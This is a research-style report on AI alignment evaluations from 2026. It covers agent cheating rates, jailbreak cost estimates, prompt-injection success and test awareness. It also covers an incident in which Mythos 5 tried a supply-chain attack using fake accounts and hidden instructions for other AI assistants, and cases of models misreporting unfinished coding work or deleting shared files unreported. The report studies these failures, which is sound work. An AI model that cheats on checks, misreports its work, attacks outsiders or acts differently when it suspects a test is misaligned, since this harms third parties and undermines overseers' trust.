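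*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios take place in 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, the agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

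| Model or group | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places in a comparison of AI agents, with the least fraudulent ranked first, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. The open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. Only Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, both closed, did worse than all of them.

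The margins of error are wide because there are only 25 scenarios. The plausible range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order among the leaders is uncertain, but a margin that size can't explain the gap between 4.1% and 50.9%. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and keeps the test items private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers, so it isn't fully independent of the companies it ranks.

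These results complicate the idea that alignment mainly restricts users, since a user has less control over an agent that deletes a colleague's work to clear disk space. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, told TechCrunch that a company hosting an open-weight model itself would want to know that the model is reasonably aligned by default. This evidence suggests that someone who chooses an open-weight model for the freedom to modify it also takes on more of the work of aligning it.

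The results fit a general link between capability and alignment less well. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the worst score of all, though it was strong enough for OpenAI to use as one of three rivals in its launch comparison for Astra, according to Futurum's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. Scores also differed widely within a single company. Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Opus 5.5, and more often than one of Google's Gemini 4 models.

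The UK's AI Security Institute had earlier looked for cheating among five models from OpenAI and Anthropic in cybersecurity tests, where the models had to find hidden strings of text by an approved route. All five tried shortcuts or prohibited actions, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. How often they did so didn't correlate with how capable they were. The institute thinks the cause lies in how developers train and align each model, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Five strong models from two companies may not differ enough in ability for a correlation to show. Even so, the finding is evidence against the simple view that a model stops cheating once it is capable enough.

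The models also rank differently on Gray Swan's other tests. Indirect prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page. The tracker gives the chance that at least one of 15 different attacks succeeds. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, at 2.3% and 2.5%, with the Claude models close behind. Two open models, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, were at 64.7% and 94.3%. If the attacks were independent and equally strong, about one in 15 would work on Kimi and about one in six on Nemotron. On this test, the gap between closed and open models is much clearer than any ranking of the closed ones.

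OpenAI also leads Google at resisting requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, but by a smaller margin than on cheating. A single attempt to get past the safeguards on chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time with Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the figures were 2.9% and 6.2%.

### Refusals with and without filters

*Toward a safer future* (2026), from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, introduced a Safety Index covering 56 models. The index combines four public evaluations with one of the company's own, which checks whether common tricks can get past a model's refusals. To compare safety with ability, the launch charts plotted both the index and the refusal rate against the company's measure of intelligence.

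Unlike Hall's test, the index includes harmless requests of the same types as the harmful ones. It averages the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless ones that it answers, with more weight on the first, so a model that refused everything would lose marks. For now, the index covers only harms with no legitimate use. It leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy, where the right answer depends more on judgement or context. Users are also likely to disagree with a company's restrictions in those areas, so a high score is little guide to how confining a model feels in practice.

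The index is an imperfect test of the correlation because Artificial Analysis tested closed and open-weight models under different conditions. It tested closed models through their makers' own services, with any external filters in place, and ran open-weight models on its own machines without such filters. Suppose two models have had identical training and each refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests. If one is sold behind a filter that catches half of the remaining 20, its refusal rate is 90%, while the other, which is available to download, gets 80%. If the closed models on the chart are also the more intelligent ones, the filters alone will make safety appear to rise with intelligence.

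The company deliberately included filters in its tests to simulate what a motivated attacker would meet. That was the right choice for that purpose, and it also suits the claim that companies restrict their strongest products most, since filters are part of heavy alignment. But including filters makes it harder to tell whether better training produces capability and good behaviour together. The chart of open-weight models alone is more useful for that question, because none of them had filters. A comparison of closed models could address it by counting only the refusals that came from the model itself.

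### The price of getting past the safeguards

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, took an approach that depends even more on filters. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a reliable way around the safeguards of four closed models. A method counted as reliable if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject such as chemical weapons or hacking.

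| Model | Estimated cost to an attacker |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | More than $14,000 (none found) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | More than $14,000 (none found) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Less than $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for every subject tested; $24 for hacking alone |

By these estimates, the two best-defended models cost at least 240 times as much to defeat as Grok did. FAR.AI warns that a good result doesn't certify a model as secure, because FAR.AI tested a representative set of attacks and held some back. It also calls its figures optimistic, since they assume a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's tools. For some of the models, an expert could find about ten times as many ways past the defenses.

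This is close to a direct measure of heavy alignment, since it reflects how much work a company has put into its defences. FAR.AI attributes the strongest safeguards to more than a year of steady investment in several layers of protection, and found that every weakness was to a known type of attack for which a defence already existed. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched or beat the Claude models on science questions, so a lack of capability is unlikely to explain why it was so much easier to defeat. But the test covered only four models, and the two that did well came from OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies that also did best in Gray Swan's test of cheating and whose models resisted every direct request in Hall's March test. Agreement among these tests makes it more believable that these two companies restrict and train their models more thoroughly than most rivals. It adds very little evidence about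 whether capable models in general are well aligned, because it concerns only those two companies.

### The exceptions

The clearest exceptions are three models with nearly identical scores on SWE-bench. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro both scored 80.6%, a difference of one problem in 500. In Hall's July test, Claude resisted 83.5% of the scenarios, Gemini 53.4% and DeepSeek 11.7%. A company could therefore reach that level of programming ability with a strict model, a moderate one or one that seldom resisted. The companies' choices depended partly on money and on whether they publish their weights.

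DeepSeek V4 Pro fits worst with the view that capability requires heavy alignment. It complied even with direct requests, so its low score doesn't come from failing to spot a hidden purpose. But its gap with other models depends heavily on the test. In an alignment index on EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* page, DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 70 out of 100, against 76 for GPT-5.5 and 73 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek by six points there and by 71 points in Hall's test. The index's range may be narrow partly because most models score above 90 on one part of it, which leaves little room for differences.

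A single label such as "well aligned" or "poorly aligned" doesn't describe Google's models very well. Gemini 3.1 Pro had top science scores but middling resistance and safeguards that were easy to defeat. Google's later models are also inconsistent. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more than any other model, while the Gemini 4 models were among the hardest to mislead with hidden instructions.

Grok is closed and comes from a large developer, but it did badly on both cheating and safeguards. It did become stricter on Hall's scenarios, with resistance rising from 25.2% in Grok 4.20 to 37.9% in Grok 4.3 and 66% in Grok 4.5. None of the three has a published SWE-bench score, so the July data can't show whether resistance rose along with programming ability. Grok also doesn't come last in everything, since Vetto, a little-known evaluator, ranked Grok 4.3 above several Claude and GPT models on political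 neutrality.

Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, departs from the pattern in the opposite direction. It resisted 90.3% of Hall's scenarios, one scenario fewer than Fable 5. Including K3 with its predecessor's SWE-bench score of 80.2% would lower the correlation from 0.91 to 0.66. That probably exaggerates its effect, because K3 itself is likely to score higher.

Resistance among Chinese companies' models ranged from 1% for DeepSeek V3.2 to 90.3% for Kimi K3, almost the full range in the table. National rules can't explain differences that large among companies in the same country. Kimi's result therefore also undermines the explanation in Live in the Future that some Chinese models are more compliant because Chinese rules restrict topics rather than actions, which leaves the models willing to do most kinds of work.

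Kimi's caution about political power didn't extend to hacking. When the UK and US institutes tested it, its safeguards failed to stop it from developing exploits. Its weights are also public, so a user who wants control could train out its refusals, even though it starts out nearly as resistant as Claude.

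## Tests and audits: are heavily aligned models well aligned?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models usually do best on tests of behaviour. But the scores could overstate how well aligned the models are if the tests partly measure ability, or if the models recognise that they are being tested. Outside researchers who looked more closely in 2026 found serious misbehaviour in several of the most heavily aligned models.

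### Safety tests that measure ability

BBQ, a common test of social bias, comes in two versions. Both might describe a 25-year-old and an 80-year-old in a phone shop and ask which of them couldn't work the phone. The ambiguous version doesn't give enough information to tell, so the right answer is that it's unknown, and a model that picks the 80-year-old is relying on a stereotype. In the disambiguated version, the text identifies who had trouble, so a model can get the answer mostly by reading carefully.

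The 2024 paper *Safetywashing* measured how closely tests like these track general ability. The researchers took 26 chat models' scores on 12 tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and rescaled them so that every test had the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varied most between models. This sum, which accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results, was each model's capability score. They calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety test, with every safety test scored so that higher meant safer.

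| Test | What it checks | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| BBQ, disambiguated | Answering when the text gives the answer | 76.8% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting known tricks for getting harmful answers | −31.4% |
| BBQ, ambiguous | Not guessing from stereotypes | −37.3% |
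| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

The 12 ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the disambiguated half of BBQ tracks ability at least as well as a typical ability test. But Google DeepMind had reported results on it as a measure of safety. About half of the safety benchmarks in the study had this problem. The more capable models also knew more about ethics but were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, so a high score for moral knowledge is weak evidence of good conduct.

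The formula used to score a test can have the same effect. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right, and a common measure of it is the Brier score, where lower is better. If a model always states confidence c and is right a share p of the time, its Brier score is (p − c)² + p × (1 − p). A model that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.24. An overconfident model that is 99% confident and right 90% of the time gets a better score, about 0.10, because the second term shrinks as accuracy rises above 50%. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, while a measure based on the first term alone had a correlation of 20.1%. By the second measure, chat models were worse calibrated than base models, with an average error 11.5% higher, so post-training seems to have made this form of honesty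 worse.

*Safetywashing* urged the makers of safety tests to publish each test's correlation with capability, and developers to claim progress on safety only when it exceeds what extra capability would have brought. Some evaluators now do something similar. Artificial Analysis plots its Safety Index against intelligence, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) checked whether cheating in its cybersecurity tests was related to capability. A low correlation doesn't make a test good, since random scores would also have a low correlation.

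Fixed tests can also make more capable models look better aligned, because the tasks are easier for them. Redwood Research argues that models misbehave most on tasks near the limit of what they can do. If a company gives the same tasks to each new, more capable model, misbehaviour may fall even if the new models behave just as badly on tasks they struggle with.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that suspects it is being tested can distort the result in either direction. It may attack people and websites that it thinks are simulated because it expects nobody to get hurt, and the test will then exaggerate how badly it behaves in real use. It may also behave well only because it realises that the testers are checking its alignment, which will make it look safer than it is.

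Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of alignment test runs when it doesn't detect the test, and never when it does. If it detects the test in 10% of runs, it will misbehave in 18% of them overall. If its successor detects the test in 90% of runs, the figure falls to 2%. The developer could report a ninefold improvement even though the new model misbehaves just as often when it doesn't detect the test.

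Researchers look for these suspicions in the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but the model may not write them all down. In one AISI evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 wrote that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the evaluation was for, it correctly mentioned alignment 45% of the time, though the question may have prompted some of those answers.

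Models sometimes suspect a simulation during real work as well. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that this happened in 0.76% of its internal traffic, according to *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the AISI study that included this evaluation. In AISI's simulated scenarios, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tools' results were fabricated. The two figures come from different settings, so they can't show exactly how well OpenAI's models tell a test from real work, but they suggest that good or bad behaviour in a simulation may not carry over to real work.

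### What Mythos 5 did in July 2026

On July 28, 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. The institute had been asking AI agents to hack into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. It had deliberately left them connected to the internet and switched off some safety filters. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those 10 runs to Mythos 5, which took part in 43 runs overall.

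In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that the real target might install. It submitted the code to a stranger's open-source project, created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into approving it, and left hidden instructions meant to trick other AI coding assistants. The attempt failed, and AISI found no evidence of harm. Anthropic called the fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

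Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas", so it might have honestly mistaken them for part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by replaying the incident. On long tasks, the software periodically replaces the record of a model's work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Then they either let the model continue, with another program simulating the internet, or asked it direct questions.

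With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It still attacked in every run with all 16, so evidence that a real person would suffer did not stop it. When the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, often attacked when they would say, if asked, that attacking would harm real people. Opus 5.5 never attacked. When the researchers instead asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

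Mythos 5 often gave poor arguments for thinking the maintainer was simulated. It pointed to a file of instructions for Claude in the project, though plenty of human programmers keep such files. It sometimes cited the date, 2026, which was the year the model came out. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument, and every one favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated and so acceptable to target. If the model had just been bad at judging evidence, some of its mistakes should have favoured the opposite conclusion. It also made more of these arguments than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers call this motivated reasoning, and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task.

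Motivated reasoning also makes misbehaviour harder to catch. Anthropic uses automated monitors to review its models' actions. It concluded that its offline monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in a separate incident, because the model's reasoning made the actions sound acceptable.

### Was it only Mythos 5?

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. Each challenge specified a target and offered chances to attack outsiders. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to a third party, and the main explanation in its reasoning when it did not.

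| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
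| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly decided that an attack would be wrong or outside its instructions, while GPT-5.5 mostly concluded that it couldn't carry one out. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's inclinations might well have attacked.

Anthropic had judged Mythos 5's behaviour roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's. Mythos 5 behaved far worse on this test, although Opus 4.8 ran out of room for its reasoning in 153 of 200 runs and might have attacked more often with more space. Astra had behaved far better than Sol in OpenAI's own hacking test, but here it attacked outsiders more than four times as often as Sol. Astra's belief that its tools were returning fabricated results may partly explain this. But the attacks still broke its instructions, and a model that wrongly decided its surroundings were fake during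 real work could do the same.

The newer Claude models are the best evidence in this study that alignment work succeeds, since the attack rate fell from 60% with Mythos 5 to 1% or less. But these models were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test, so AISI won't confidently credit the improvement to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or test awareness caused the drop. Both may have contributed, and the study can't separate their effects. All the scenarios also involved hacking, so they can't show how the models behave on ordinary tasks, such as making a spreadsheet.

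Anthropic accepts much of the criticism. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which it published in August, attributes this incident and three others to poor operational security, motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In the other three, Claude models broke into real computer systems after an outside evaluation partner mistakenly connected the models to the internet. Anthropic found those three by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but a fourth incident later turned up among relevant transcripts that the search had missed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Anthropic's later scan of roughly 481 million transcripts, which found no others as serious. This suggests that Claude rarely does this, provided the scan could recognise an attack that the model had convinced itself was justified.

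### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The AISI study looked at one kind of misconduct. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic made a much broader argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. It claims that the models probably have no strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment it knows about should do little harm, and that severe, unnoticed misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely. It expects safeguards to catch much of the harm from any remaining misalignment. Anthropic also concedes that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

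Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples left out of the public version gave them a worse impression of the company's monitoring than the public evidence had.

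If the models are low-risk mostly because they can't yet do enough damage, the low rating will stop being accurate as they become more capable, unless alignment and safeguards improve at least as quickly. This explanation is nearly the opposite of the idea that capable models are safe because companies align them heavily.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. METR made small changes after the company's feedback but kept its conclusions.

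### System cards and daily use

A critique from Redwood Research describes misbehaviour that is far less dramatic and much more likely to affect ordinary customers. Its author had used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 heavily on long, difficult projects and found them much less trustworthy than their system cards suggested.

In one case, Opus 4.5 had to convert a program to a different way of handling several jobs at once. It wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program running on the old ones, then described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. The existing tests passed because the code they checked hadn't changed. When the author asked whether it had really done the conversion, it said it hadn't.

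In another case, several copies of a model worked on the same problem and one of them cheated blatantly. Another copy merged and summarised their results without clearly flagging the cheating, though it described the problem immediately when the author asked. Similarly, in AISI's replay, Mythos 5 could judge an attack correctly when asked directly and then carry it out anyway. A test of direct questions would overstate how well aligned both models are.

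The author tried to fix the problem with checklists and AI reviewers. One safeguard kept the model working until it reported that it had finished everything on the list, but some of these reports were false. The reviewers helped, but misleading write-ups fooled them too.

Redwood Research offers several reasons for the contrast with the system cards. The author used the models in unusual ways, on tasks near the limit of their ability and with little supervision. Anthropic may also have tuned its models too closely to its own tests and its employees' experience. The author thinks these reasons explain only part of the gap and that commercial incentives to play down problems may explain some of the rest.

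This is mostly one person's experience, without counts or a comparison group, and the author admits that some failures may reflect a lack of ability more than bad alignment. People who work closely with a model on routine programming should see fewer such failures. The author gives a 70% chance that these problems will shrink greatly within a year, but predicts that similar ones will persist on work that even experts find hard to check. The newer Claude models' low cheating rates in Gray Swan's December test are consistent with the predicted improvement. However, Gray Swan looked for clear violations, which are easier to score than overselling mediocre research.

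In its August statement, Anthropic acknowledges motivated reasoning and points out that earlier system cards had already described it. The disagreement with Redwood Research therefore seems mostly about how common and serious the problem is in daily use.

### What training does to a model's character

Redwood Research and AISI both suspect that training rewarded this kind of behaviour, but neither could examine the training itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), by Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, provides more direct evidence.

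Researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader would reward one thing and that its users or developers wanted another, then checked which it followed. Later versions followed the grader more often. The result comes from one run, and safety training might have changed it. Even so, it is a problem for the theory that capability and alignment improve together because they share the same training. The training that improves a model's problem-solving can also teach it to put its score ahead of the person it is working for.

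Other training can reduce misbehaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic report experiments on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on their ethical dilemmas cut the model's own misbehaviour to about zero on a test that put it in fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories of AI systems behaving well also helped. When the researchers trained a model directly on cases like those in the test, its score improved, but it did no better on separate audits.

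That last result is a reason for caution about the alignment scores in launch announcements, because a company that trains a model on examples resembling its alignment tests could get excellent scores while barely improving the model's behavior elsewhere. The advice training was more promising because teaching the model to advise people on their problems also improved its own conduct.

Jack Lindsey was less optimistic in a December 2026 update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some methods carried over and others didn't. AISI suggests that Mythos 5's alignment training may have generalised poorly, working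 for direct questions but failing on a long, difficult task.

### Most heavily aligned, best behaved or safest?

These audits don't contradict the claim that the strongest models are the most heavily aligned, because that claim is about how much alignment work companies do. Nobody found that Anthropic had neglected this work on Mythos 5. If anything, the incident shows that a model can receive a lot of alignment work and still attack a stranger's software project.

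Some of the most capable models are also the best behaved in some tests. Opus 5.5 did very well in AISI's scenarios. But Mythos 5 attacked outsiders much more often than the less capable Opus 4.8, and among OpenAI's models the rate rose with each new generation, from GPT-5.5 to Sol to Astra. Greater capability doesn't seem to improve behaviour automatically, and on hard tasks it may remove the obstacles to bad behaviour.

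The evidence doesn't support calling the most capable models the safest. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* argues that stronger models are more likely to develop serious misalignment that nobody detects, that people will trust them with more important work, and that they can do more damage if they turn against their users. It estimates that if a company took no special precautions, AI systems that tripled the speed of AI research would carry a risk about as bad as a 0.25% chance of an AI takeover. The figure rises to 5% for systems that sped up the research tenfold and 25% for systems that could do all of it. These are one researcher's guesses, but Anthropic's own assessment has moved in the same direction. According to a blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating for misalignment risk from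 "very low" to "low" while it was releasing models it considered well aligned.

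## Who can afford a frontier model: compute and the open-weight lag

Only a few companies can raise the money to train a frontier model, and those companies can also pay for alignment researchers, human graders, outside testers and filters. That alone could make the strongest models the most heavily aligned, even if neither alignment nor capability improved the other.

If every developer spent 5% of its budget on safety, a company with $20 billion would spend $1 billion and a company with $200 million would spend $10 million. A filter for weapons questions probably costs both about the same to design, so the smaller company may have to choose between the filter and testers, while the larger one can pay for both. The larger company can also train the stronger model, so safety will seem to rise with capability.

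### Training costs and computing power

In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that training costs had grown two- to threefold a year for eight years. They forecast that the largest models would cost over $1 billion by 2027. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, follows the trend to July 2026 with data from the research group Epoch AI. By then, the most expensive training run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's. That increase took a little over three years, so costs about doubled each year, which is the low end of the earlier range.

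The final training run is only part of what a frontier model costs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments, and that serving customers took about half of all its compute in 2025. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple the year before.

Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. That was more than it spent in the first half of the year, based on the figure in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports quarterly revenue of $17.0 billion and $895.4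 billion in compute commitments. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI.

Epoch AI measures computing power in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same amount of arithmetic. The table gives its estimates for December 2025, with 90% ranges. Each share is a fraction of an assumed 16 million H100 equivalents running worldwide, the reference figure in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

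| Developer | H100 equivalents in use | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | 6% |
| SpaceXAI, which makes Grok | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70) | 4% |

The five shares add up to about 38%, or about half if slow installation meant that only 12 million were running. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that cloud customers and other parts of Google, rather than DeepMind, use much of it.

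Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the computing power in the leading chips sold in recent years. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) count by where the chips went, which puts China's share since 2022 at about 10% and the United States' at 72%. By either measure, Chinese developers have far less computing power to work with than their American rivals.

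### What alignment costs

A similar table for safety spending would be much harder to compile. Epoch AI's figures combine research, training and everyday use. Developers also teach refusals and skills in the same training runs, so even a company's own accountants would have trouble separating the costs.

Experiments suggest that basic safety measures can take little compute. Huang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests in ten minutes on eight chips, and O'Brien and colleagues used less than 1% of their training compute to filter out dangerous biology. Any company that can train a large model can therefore also give it basic refusal training, although doing so without damaging the model's other skills takes more care.

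The later layers are expensive. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's external work with tools, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for misconduct, and FAR.AI attributed the strongest safeguards to more than a year of steady investment. A shortage of money could explain why a model has weak defences, but it doesn't explain well why a model hardly refuses anything.

### How far behind open weights are

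Users who want to retrain a model or run it privately need its weights, and the best downloadable models come out some months after closed models of the same ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag by counting back from the day a developer published a model's weights to the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. The scores come from Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale.

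Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4. By December 3, with no better open model available, the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Raschka gives release-day lags of 64 to 175 days for five open models since 2024, with no clear trend.

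*How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, measures the lag on 17 benchmarks as the time between a closed model first passing a threshold, such as 50%, and an open model passing it. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek R1 passed the same ones in January 2025, so the gap for each of those thresholds is 4.3 months.

Epoch AI compares models on its own index of general ability, and its *Open-weight models* lists results for narrower skills, including furniture assembly. The UK's AISI measured hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Epoch AI did the same in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

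| Source | What it measured | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | General ability, Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January | May 2026 | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Nine public benchmarks | 2026 | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Eight private benchmarks | 2026 | 8–10 months |
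| AISI | Hacking | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |

The lag is almost twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones. Developers can train on benchmark questions that are online, deliberately or by accident, and open models seem to gain more from this. But part of the longer lag on private benchmarks may be an artefact of testing, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese open models through outside hosting companies, whose copies sometimes perform slightly worse.

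A change of tests can also change the measured gap overnight. On October 27, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a harder version of its Intelligence Index, with 60% of the weight on private test sets or held-out answers. The gap between the best closed model and the best open one went from 3 points to 12, though points on the two versions aren't the same size, so open models did not become four times as far behind. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 46, but Moonshot hadn't published Kimi's weights yet. The best models that anyone could download scored 32, which was 26 points behind Opus and lower than Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5. The release of Kimi's weights eight days later closed more than half of that 26-point gap.

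The gap also varies by task, which an overall score doesn't show. On a set of scientific research tasks, Kimi scored 34% and the leader 63%, but Kimi came first on Terminal-Bench 4.0, the test of programming agents. Switching to Kimi might therefore be a large loss for a scientist but a very small one for a programmer. The closed models' top scores also depend on paying for maximum effort. Opus 5.5 scored 58 at about $10 a task, but only 35 at its low setting, at about $1 a task.

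The two estimates for hacking overlap, although they cover different open models. In its own tests, AISI found a lag of about four months on narrow tasks and closer to seven on simulated networks, where a model must carry out a long attack by itself. It considers the second figure weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than tasks. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. In December, AISI judged that the gap had "broadly held".

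Sources agree less on whether open models are catching up in general. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and work as agents. In each era, open models took half as long to match the first closed model as they had in the era before. According to the LessWrong post, the gap was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since. These findings are compatible because the paper measures only how long open models took to match the first closed model of each era, while the post also includes thresholds that closed models passed later. Open developers may be getting faster at copying a breakthrough while falling behind on the improvements that follow it.

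Most of these lags apply to users who can run the largest open models. For models that fit on a home graphics card, Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the lag was up to a year. None of the figures includes unreleased closed models, so the lag behind the best model in existence is longer.

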